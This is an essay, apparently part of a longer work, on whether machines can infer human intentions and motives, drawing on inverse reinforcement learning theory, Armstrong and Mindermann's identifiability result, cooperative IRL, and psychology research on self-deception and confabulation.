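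Second-person accounts also count against some machines much more than others. A program that reads the minutes of Ana's meetings only observes her, but a chatbot can ask her why she offered and revise its answer when she says that the client frightens her. On Hutto's account, language models even get part of what children get, because their training text contains a vast number of stories about people acting for reasons. They don't share these stories with an adult, unless human feedback during training counts as a limited version of that.

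In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Melanie Mitchell recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"). After an error, it tried to work out what she had meant to do, and it was right surprisingly often. But she thinks machines need humanlike concepts to grasp what people mean by words such as "kindness" or "truthfulness". For example, people sometimes want an assistant to withhold part of the truth to protect someone's privacy or avoid an insult, and it is hard to specify when. She considers giving machines humanlike concepts the most important open problem in AI. She also argues that human intelligence depends closely on people's goals and values, their sense of self and their social and cultural surroundings, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests it could work without them. In early 2026, she told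 WBUR that what language models do is very different from what humans do.

The best reply is to take human needs one at a time and ask whether understanding a person who has the need requires feeling it or only knowing about it. A midwife who has never given birth can know very well what a woman in labour wants and why. Someone indifferent to status can learn that another person cares about it and what that person will do to get it. But the midwife has felt other kinds of pain. It is much less obvious that something that has never felt anything unpleasant could grasp why a person in agony would do almost anything to make the pain stop.

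People who think that felt needs matter for understanding others should be able to name judgments about people that only a creature with those needs gets right. One possible example is judging how much someone would mind embarrassment compared with losing a free evening. People may judge this partly from their own experience, while a machine might estimate it from what many other people have said and done. If the machine's estimates were just as good, defenders of this view would have to explain what feeling adds to understanding apart from accuracy.

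Second-person accounts and Mitchell's position both allow that machines could in principle understand intentions. Second-person accounts count against understanding in systems that only watch people, while Mitchell's position counts against it in systems that have no goals and values of their own. But Mitchell thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing, so her position allows that a machine with such an upbringing could understand intentions.

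### Borrowed goals

An AI agent books a train ticket for Ana because she asked it to and because developers trained it to do what users ask. Some critics conclude from this that AI agents have no goals independent of the people who make and use them. They argue that a system without its own goals has no desires or intentions, and therefore no mental states, so it could not understand the mental states of others.

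People who build machines do not always give them the goal they intended. Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards, which nobody had wanted. Critics can reasonably answer that a machine given the wrong goal still did not arrive at that goal for itself.

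The bigger problem is that the origin of a goal does not settle whose goal it is. If Ana's manager told her to review the report, and she has since planned her Thursday around it and turned down lunch, the intention is hers by Bratman's standard. People did not choose to need food or approval either. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) draws on Dennett to propose a test for free will that ignores where goals came from. The test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to treat an AI system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. A similar test could be used for intentions.

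A critic might say instead that nothing is at stake for the agent. If the report goes out with errors, Ana will be embarrassed, but the agent that helped her will lose nothing it cares about. This is a better objection, but it is a version of the argument about felt needs and no longer depends on who supplied the goal.

Having intentions and understanding other people's intentions are different abilities, so an argument that machines lack the first needs separate support to show that they lack the second. A cat has goals that no designer gave it, but it doesn't understand why Ana offered to review the report. An uncontroversial example of understanding without intentions is harder to find. The goal-inference models of Baker and colleagues infer the goal of a moving dot and have no goals of their own, but critics will deny that they understand the dot. Critics may also say that understanding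 is itself a mental state, so a system without mental states understands nothing, whatever it can do. That would make the conclusion true almost by definition, and would leave open whether the system represents Ana's intention accurately and can work out what she would do if her plans changed.

People design all machines, so if having a maker is enough to disqualify a system, then no machine can understand, even in principle. If a goal that began with someone else can become a system's own, as the report became Ana's, then the argument applies only to systems in which this has not happened, and the critics need to explain how to identify them.

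## The view that behaviour cannot reveal what people want

Ruth tells her friends that she wants to quit smoking, and on her way home she buys a packet of cigarettes. She may want to quit but lack the willpower. She may prefer to go on smoking, and say otherwise because her friends expect it. Or she may buy cigarettes out of habit, regardless of what she wants. Her friends have known her for years and still disagree about which explanation is right.

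Defenders of the third view hold that watching someone for longer cannot by itself settle what they want, because the same behaviour fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Unlike the previous section's arguments against machine understanding, which were about what a machine might lack, this argument is about the evidence, so it applies to Ruth's friends as much as to a machine.

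### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, which is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what someone did and looks for a reward function that explains it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was the first paper to state the problem formally. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to the goal inference of Baker and colleagues, but it usually searches a much wider range of possible wants than three marked points in a maze.

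The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving as an example. To write a reward function for good driving, a programmer would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. With inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer can instead collect records of people driving, and the system infers the weights from them.

Many reward functions fit the same records. One of them is zero everywhere. If no outcome is worth anything, every way of driving is equally good, including whatever the driver did. To choose among the reward functions, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own. They favoured those that make the driver's actions much better than the next-best ones and that reward only a few situations. These preferences are sensible, but what a driver wants may not satisfy them.

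Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in a reward function, for example, doesn't change the driver's preferences. Observers can resolve some of the remaining ambiguity by watching the same person in different surroundings. A driver who always takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and an observer can find out which by watching her in a town where the fastest road has lights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 how observations from sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Ana's reply to a private message similarly helped to distinguish between her two possible motives.

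But Cao and colleagues assumed that the observer knows how the person chooses. In their case, the person mostly picks better actions, with some randomness. Ruth's friends do not know how she chooses. They are unsure both what she wants and how well her behaviour serves it.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. They split the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, represents what Ruth wants. The planner, p, is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her good sense, weaknesses and mistakes. Together they produce her policy, π, a complete rule for what she would do in every situation:

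p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the observer already knows the policy π, which makes the observer's job as easy as possible. Such an observer can predict Ruth perfectly, even in unfamiliar situations, and has nothing more to learn from watching her. The observer must still work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

If Ruth were a perfect planner with reward function R, she would always choose the action that R ranks highest. A perfectly perverse planner always chooses the action that its reward function ranks lowest. If its reward function were −R, which reverses the sign of every value in R, it would choose the same actions as the perfect planner. A third kind of planner ignores its reward function and produces Ruth's policy regardless, so its reward function can be zero.

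Ruth does not have to be rational for this to work, because an observer can build a suitable reward function out of her behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the most reward | 1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | Ruth wants to do exactly what she does |
| Always takes the action with the least reward | −1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | Ruth wants to do anything but what she does |
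| Does what Ruth does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Ruth wants nothing |

All three pairs predict the same behaviour from Ruth in every possible situation. A planner that ignores its reward function also fits her behaviour whatever reward function it is paired with, even one on which she most wants to be a lighthouse keeper. Without some assumption about planners, her behaviour does not narrow down what she wants. Observing her in new surroundings will not help, because π already includes what she would do there.

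### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Nobody would take these explanations of Ruth seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, does not rule them out, even though scientists often use it to reject contrived explanations.

They measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits Ruth's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. Adding a few lines to the program for the policy is enough to construct any of the three pairs in the table. For example, to get the pair on which Ruth wants nothing, one adds an instruction to ignore the reward function and another to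 set every reward to zero. Each of the absurd pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits, so a preference for simplicity cannot rule it out.

The same reasoning applies to reversed wants. If a realistic planner and reward function explain Ruth's behaviour, then reversing both gives an explanation that fits just as well and takes very little extra code. A machine that relied on simplicity could conclude that Ruth hates everything she loves.

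Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation would be considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so preferring simple explanations would lead to the wrong answer. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of a shopper would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, but the policy contains the prices she would pay without separating out the mistakes.

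The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Ruth was the shortest program, but they would need to know the correct explanation first. Considering how long programs take to run does not solve the problem either.

The theorem proves that anyone who infers wants from behaviour needs an assumption about how rational people are, or about what they are likely to want, and that this assumption cannot come from the behaviour itself. It does not prove that the inference is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgments often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. The theorem applies to humans as well, so it gives no reason to think machines are worse at this than people.

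The theorem does create a problem for anyone who thinks that predicting people well enough is the same as understanding them, because the observer can predict everything Ruth would do without knowing what she wants. Dennett thought such rival interpretations were negligible in practice. He could reasonably refuse to count the pairs in the table as interpretations, since the intentional stance treats people as more or less rational. But that is the assumption the theorem requires. It rules out a Ruth who always does the opposite of what she wants, but is much less help in deciding whether a fairly rational woman who buys cigarettes is making a mistake.

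### Three explanations of Ruth's cigarettes

Ruth's friends disagree about how to explain her behaviour. Their explanations are all plausible, and each combines a want with a way of planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cigarettes give her pleasure worth 4 tonight and harm her later.

A smoker who values smoking at 4 might buy cigarettes for any of three reasons. If she is weak-willed, the harm might matter to her at 6, but she counts anything that is not immediate at half its value, so at the shop she compares 4 with 3 and buys. If she truly prefers smoking, the harm might matter to her at only 3, and she counts it in full, so she makes the same comparison and buys. If she buys out of habit, she compares nothing and does what she did yesterday, so her purchase is no evidence of what she wants.

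An observer can try to separate these explanations by changing the circumstances. A friend might offer to have the shop refuse to serve Ruth next week. The pleasure and the harm are now both in the future, so a weak-willed Ruth halves both, compares a pleasure of 2 with a harm of 3, and accepts. A Ruth who truly prefers smoking still compares 4 with 3, and declines. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern with money. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day they sometimes take the $100.

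If Ruth accepts her friend's offer, weak will looks like the better explanation. But someone who believes she truly prefers smoking can say she also likes her friends to see her trying, and that this is worth 2 to her. Refusing the offer would gain her only 1, so she accepts. If she accepts a secret offer too, perhaps she likes to think of herself as someone who is trying.

These additions sound increasingly far-fetched only because of what we already believe about people. Most of us assume that a decision made calmly a week ahead is a better guide to what someone wants than one made at the counter with a craving. Ruth's behaviour does not establish this. Someone could argue that she knows best what smoking is worth to her at the moment she wants a cigarette.

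Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to help her. An AI assistant shopping for her should probably leave cigarettes off the list if she is weak-willed and include them if she truly prefers smoking. If she buys them out of habit, the assistant would do better to ask her. It might predict her purchases equally well under all three explanations, so it could not decide what to do from the accuracy of its predictions.

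### Unlimited data and human error

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2015. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table, a little like Block's, that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He called this the "easy" goal inference problem, since real machines have far less to work with, and he thought it was still far from solved.

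Christiano argues that a machine needs the most accurate model of Ruth it can get to imitate her, but even a perfect model would only predict what she does, including how often she buys cigarettes. To make better decisions for her than she makes herself, the machine also has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and greater accuracy does not reveal that. He therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair", although most researchers had treated it as a detail and represented errors as random noise. He doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing all of human behaviour.

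Christiano also raises the possibility that the question has no good answer. Evolution produced human decision-making, and people are not rational agents with some noise added. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what Ruth's friends are wondering about. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question is badly defined, which would be worse for machines trying to help people than if it were only hard.

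He makes an exception for narrow tasks. People driving from one place to another behave roughly rationally, and a simple model of their mistakes is good enough. He does not expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. If he is right, success at inferring what drivers want is poor evidence that the same methods would work for Ruth.

### Nearly correct models of people

A perfect model of human error may not be necessary if a nearly correct one gives nearly correct answers. Skalse and Abate (2024) tested this idea mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They studied the standard assumptions about how people choose, such as that people always choose the best action, or choose better actions more often. They measured the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1,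 where 0 means the two rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

If a model of human behaviour is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about how actions affect the world, it cannot guarantee an inferred reward function within 0.5 of the true one, a distance that Skalse and Abate regard as very large. For a broad class of models, the inferred reward function can have almost the largest possible error even when the difference between predicted and real behaviour is arbitrarily small. The standard models do tolerate one mistake, being wrong about how random people's choices are.

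An invented example shows why a small error about discounting can matter so much. Suppose smoking gives Ruth 900 units of pleasure tonight and 1,000 units of misery tomorrow. If she values tomorrow at 90% of today, these cancel out, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. She would behave the same way if she felt neither, so a system that assumes 90% cannot tell from her behaviour whether she feels them. If she actually values tomorrow at 89%, the pleasure and misery together are worth 10 to her. If both were a hundred times larger, they would be worth 1,000, which could outweigh most of what she cares about. A system that still assumed 90% would treat them as cancelling out, so it would have to attribute her decisions to some other want.

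These theorems show that large errors can occur, but not how often they do. Skalse and Abate accept that some of the problems might go away if researchers could rule out strange reward functions in advance, although that risks ruling out the true one. A longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors but better models reduced them. Improving the model therefore seems worthwhile even though large errors would remain possible. Skalse and Abate add that a wrong reward function may do no harm when the aim is only to imitate someone, but it matters when the aim is to find out what the person wants.

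Mistakes can even be informative. In an example from Chan and colleagues' *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer can tell which reward is larger, but only if he knows that she is an optimist.

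### Learning people's biases from data

One reply to the third view is that machines could learn which mistakes people tend to make. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who treats mistakes as random cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people usually underestimate how long things take would let the observer infer the first.

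Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They used simulated people who moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, some gave in to temptation, and others took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it. Because the theorem rules out learning planners and rewards from behaviour alone, the researchers assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way on similar tasks. This was not enough, because someone who consistently seeks what she wants can still behave identically to someone who consistently avoids what she wants. They therefore also assumed either that they already knew what the person wanted on some of the tasks or that the person was close to rational.

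Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network was an imprecise planner, and this imprecision worsened the results far more than the learning improved them. Much better networks exist now, so that part of the finding may be out of date, but a machine would still need to make assumptions. It could learn how Ruth plans when she has a train to catch, since it is fairly clear what she wants then, but it would have to assume that she plans in the same way when she passes the shop. Shah and colleagues think that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

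### Looking inside the planner

The theorem is about behaviour, so other kinds of evidence might get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, having concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show which was true. One version would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they were good, while the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call if they were bad.

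This is a difference in what caused the action, which is what mattered to Davidson. To use it, we have to know what the parts of the program stand for. A line labelled "chance of winning" could be calculating something else, and human brains have no labels. Looking inside a person or a machine can therefore add evidence, but that evidence still has to be interpreted.

### Treating the person as a partner

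Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot should work with a person to learn what she wants, rather than only watch her. In their model, both receive the reward set by the person's reward function, which only she knows. The robot therefore has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it. If the task is making coffee, she can explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and it can ask what a button does. Researchers often call this the assistance approach.

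In one of their examples, Ana makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and each staple 0.48. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no prior information about her preferences would then infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she has almost no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. A robot that accounts for the possibility that she is teaching it can learn from choices that would otherwise look like small mistakes.

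Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both this paper and the original one with Ng, later made the robot's uncertainty central to his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask before acting and to let them switch it off.

This approach is the most promising reply for practical purposes, since a machine that asks Ruth about the cigarettes is less likely to do something she hates than one that acts on a fixed guess about what she wants. But it still requires assumptions, because the robot cannot learn from Ana without knowing how what she wants affects what she does and says. Uncertainty is also not enough on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the machine does, its shortfall on some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

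The original model also assumes that the person acts rationally. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) relaxed that assumption in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but their method still relies on the person knowing what she wants, and Ruth may not know what she wants.

### Assumptions people share

People usually understand each other well enough, which suggests that the assumptions they share are at least adequate for everyday life. A machine could adopt the same assumptions. People write down much of what they believe about each other's wants and mistakes, for example in novels about temptation, advice columns and arguments about whether a friend really means to quit. A language model trained on this text could learn which explanation of Ruth's behaviour most people would find convincing.

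This does not contradict the theorem. The text records people's judgments, which a system can learn to predict like anything else. Treating those judgments as correct is a further assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. But people make the same assumption when they learn from their parents and friends how to interpret others, and it is hard to see why this would be acceptable for them but not for a machine.

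People also share only some of their assumptions about how to explain behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about which of two choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. A machine that learned from human judgments would learn these disagreements, and would probably give Ruth's friends the same three explanations they started with.

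Ruth's words seem to offer a way to choose between them. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem covers it, and a planner that reproduces everything Ruth does will also say "I want to quit". But if we make the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say, her words are strong evidence, and much more specific than anything she does at the shop. How reliable they are then depends on whether she is being honest with her friends and is right about herself.

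## The view that people do not know their own motives

Ruth could sincerely tell her friends that she wants to quit smoking and still be wrong. Ana might likewise say sincerely that she offered to review the report because she wanted to help, when she really offered because she wanted her manager to hear it. Defenders of the fourth view think mistakes like these are common. If so, a machine that learns about motives from what people say about themselves will learn many of their mistakes too.

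### Three ways to be wrong about oneself

Ana might be deceiving herself. She has noticed that she rarely offers help in private, but she likes to think of herself as generous, so she tells herself she has been busy. Self-deception is holding a false and usually flattering belief, often about oneself, because one is motivated to hold it.

She might instead confabulate, which means sincerely giving a reason that was not the real cause of her action. She may gain nothing by it. For example, when a colleague asks why she offered, she might give the first plausible reason that comes to mind. Or she might not know her motive, and say so if asked.

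Self-deception, confabulation and ignorance can occur together, since someone who deceives herself will often confabulate when asked for reasons. But they have different causes. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, distinguish failures that come from not wanting to know, such as repression, from those that occur because people lack full access to their own mental processes, whether or not the truth would bother them. The difference matters to anyone trying to learn Ana's motives from her own account, because self-deception usually distorts the account in her favour, while confabulation makes it more plausible than it should be. Ignorance leaves a gap in the account, which is easier to notice.

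### Whether self-deception is deliberate

Deceiving another person normally means getting them to believe something one knows to be false. On the traditional view, a self-deceiver does this to herself. Davidson defended a version of this view in "Deception and Division" (1985), arguing that the self-deceiver believes an unwelcome truth and that this belief helps cause her efforts to believe the opposite. Ana would then have to believe both that she wants credit and that she doesn't. She would also have to carry out a plan to mislead herself, although knowing about the plan would normally ruin it. Davidson proposed that a mind can be partly divided, which keeps the contradictory beliefs apart.

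Alfred Mele argues in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) that self-deception usually needs no plan and no contradictory beliefs. Ana deceives herself in believing she is generous if the belief is false, her wishes bias how she treats the evidence, this bias causes the belief, and the evidence she has better supports the opposite. She remembers the one evening she helped a colleague in private and never counts the evenings she didn't. Mele explains that wishes have this effect because people tend to guard against whichever mistake would hurt them more. Wrongly concluding that she is vain would hurt Ana more than wrongly concluding that she is generous, so she demands more evidence of vanity than of generosity.

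Mele's account seems better for ordinary cases like Ana's, because it requires only familiar kinds of bias. The psychologist Steven Pinker would not call her case self-deception, which he thinks involves two representations, one of them accurate. The dispute is partly about a word, but it affects what an investigator could find. If Pinker's definition fits Ana, her mind already contains the truth about her motive, whereas if Mele's does, there may be only the evidence she mishandled. Someone with the same evidence and no stake in the answer could then reach the right conclusion.

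### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested why evolution did not eliminate false beliefs about oneself, even though they seem harmful. If animals gain by deceiving each other, selection will also favour the ability to spot deceit. Selection should then favour some self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious" so that the deceiver does not give herself away.

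von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, develop this idea. A liar may look nervous, and has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. Someone who believes her own story avoids both problems. If Ana's manager asks whether she is angling for a promotion, she can say no without blushing.

Before 2019, few experiments had tested whether people who deceive themselves are better at deceiving others. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele reported two that year in "Deception and self-deception", with 688 participants in total. After a difficult test, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing other people that they had done well. They then privately rated their performance more highly than the other half did. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence by giving them imperfect feedback, which made those participants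 more persuasive. These results support Trivers's explanation of self-deception for beliefs about one's abilities. The experiments did not test beliefs about one's motives, which might work in the same way.

### Stockings and bystanders

Most of the classic experiments on self-knowledge involve confabulation, and their participants had little to gain by being wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

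Another of their examples is closer to Ana's case. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more bystanders there are, the less likely any one of them is to help someone in distress. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would make no difference.

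Nisbett and Wilson repeatedly found this agreement between participants and outsiders. They concluded that both groups were using the same theories about what usually causes what, many of them supplied by their culture. On this account, Ana explains her offer by considering why people offer to help and picking a reason that fits, rather than by looking inward. She will be right only if the real cause is a familiar one.

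The researchers acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might not want to admit they are less likely to help when bystanders are present.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) raises a more damaging objection to the stocking study. A shopper might examine the pairs from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it is worse than the last. Because the pairs are identical, she would end up with the right-most one. She would then be correct to say that she chose by quality and to deny that she chose by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced him. *Telling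 Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, the philosopher Louise Antony adds that the study invites confabulation because there was no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. She compares the study to judging people's colour vision in dim light.

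Together, these objections make the stocking study poor evidence about decisions that people make for reasons. The objections are weaker against the bystander experiments. A participant might truthfully say that he stayed in his seat because the situation did not seem serious. But unlike the day of the week, which does not make a flat more attractive, other people's inaction may have made the situation seem less serious. If so, he was wrong to deny that the others had influenced him.

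### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised an experiment that can detect confabulation in individual people, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

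Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. Including those they mentioned afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Some participants explained their choice by praising features that only the rejected face had, so those features cannot have been the reason for it. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so.

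*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two products, chose one, and then sampled what they thought was their choice again. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Choice blindness shows that a person can sincerely give a detailed reason for a choice she never made, but not that she was unaware of her reasons for the choice she did make. Some participants holding a photograph of a solemn face said they had chosen it for its smile, apparently remembering a real reason for choosing the other face. The stakes were also low, and people may keep better track of why they took a job than of why they preferred a photograph.

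"A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?" (2013), by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, reports a version of the experiment in which a trained interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices, without suggesting reasons. With this help, they detected 80% of the swaps. So people can be much less blind to their choices than they appeared in the original experiment. But the questioning may simply have made participants remember the faces better, and someone who remembers which face she chose can still be wrong about why she chose it.

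### Implicit motives

The psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues studied lasting motives, such as the needs for achievement, power and close relationships. They asked people to write short stories about ambiguous pictures, and trained coders counted themes in the stories, such as characters trying to impress others. *Implicit Motives* reports that the resulting scores do not substantially correlate with people's answers to questionnaires about the same needs.

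In *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (1989), McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that the questionnaires measure self-attributed motives, while the stories measure implicit motives, which are lasting and shape behaviour but are poorly reflected in what people report. They thought that implicit motives mainly predict what people spontaneously do over long periods, and that self-attributed motives mainly predict how people respond in specific situations where others' expectations are clear. Ana might say on a questionnaire that status doesn't matter to her, and decline an invitation to join a prestigious committee. But her stories might be full of people winning admiration, and over ten years she might drift into one visible role after another.

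A weak correlation would also result if one of the measures were bad, and critics have questioned the reliability of the picture stories. Stories and questionnaires also differ in format, but the overlap was still small when researchers used questionnaires about the same pictures. The difference in format therefore probably does not explain the whole gap.

Even if McClelland was right, Ana's answers to the questionnaire could still be true. Thrash and Elliot (2002) note that both types count as motives because both energise and direct behaviour. She may value modesty and also have a need for admiration that she doesn't recognise. She would be wrong to think that the motive she reports is her only one, or that it explains everything she does.

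### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers turned findings like these into a general theory in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people have a single ability for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions, and apply it to themselves much as they apply it to others. On his view, Ana cannot directly observe her own decisions or desires. She interprets her behavior, her situation, and what she feels, imagines and silently says to herself. She usually does this so quickly that the result seems to her like direct knowledge.

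Carruthers's view conflicts with Anscombe's claim that people know without observation what they are intentionally doing. He would say that Ana's knowledge that she is reviewing the report is also an interpretation, although a very reliable one. Anscombe's claim leaves more room for error about motives, since Ana may know that she is trying to finish the report but misjudge why she wants to.

Carruthers's theory predicts confabulation, because people who interpret themselves can misinterpret themselves without noticing. But much of the evidence comes from the studies that Newell and Shanks criticise. In a reply, *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) agree that researchers should improve their methods but reject the broader scepticism about unconscious processes. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree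 with Newell and Shanks that nobody has established that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences.

### When people are right about their choices

A better test would use choices that people make for reasons, and establish those reasons without relying on what people say. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that came close to this, with 1,144 participants in total. In two of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, which differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated this from the choices alone, and compared their estimates with the participants' reports.

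The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. In a third study, where participants chose between real films and then had to watch a trailer for one they had picked, the average was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

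Morris and colleagues also asked observers to describe how a participant had chosen. The observers saw all of the participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate descriptions. The participants' own descriptions were still more accurate, which counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their mental processes than outsiders do. Carruthers could reply that the participants had more to interpret, such as a memory of thinking "that kitchen is tiny," which the observers did not have.

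Accuracy varied from almost perfect to worse than chance. People who thought of themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate, so Ana's colleagues could infer little about her accuracy from her confidence in her self-knowledge. The researchers also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do when offering to help.

More importantly, these reports cover only what people wanted from a home, not why they wanted it. Someone may know that size mattered to her twice as much as traffic without knowing whether she wants a large home for her children or to impress her sister. The evidence therefore suggests that people can often report which features they considered in a deliberate choice. They are less reliable about influences that nobody thinks of as reasons, and probably about the deeper motives behind their preferences.

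### The argument that machines cannot learn real motives

Some critics of AI take the evidence on self-knowledge to show that machines could never learn people's real motives. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines learn about motives from what people say and do.
2. What people say about their motives is often wrong.
3. What people do is compatible with many different motives.
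4. Therefore, machines cannot learn people's real motives.

The first premise is broadly true if "what people say" includes what they say about each other. Ana's colleagues may have written about her more frankly than she writes about herself. Text also includes research on self-deception, so a language model can learn from Latané and Darley's results that people underestimate the influence of bystanders. In principle, machines could also use other evidence, such as brain scans, but someone would still have to interpret it.

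Morris and colleagues' results suggest that the second premise is true of some motives and much less true of others. The premise also creates a problem for the conclusion, because anyone who claims to know that people are often wrong about their motives must think that an observer can sometimes do better. Latané and Darley could say that their participants were mistaken only because they had varied the number of bystanders and seen how this influenced the participants.

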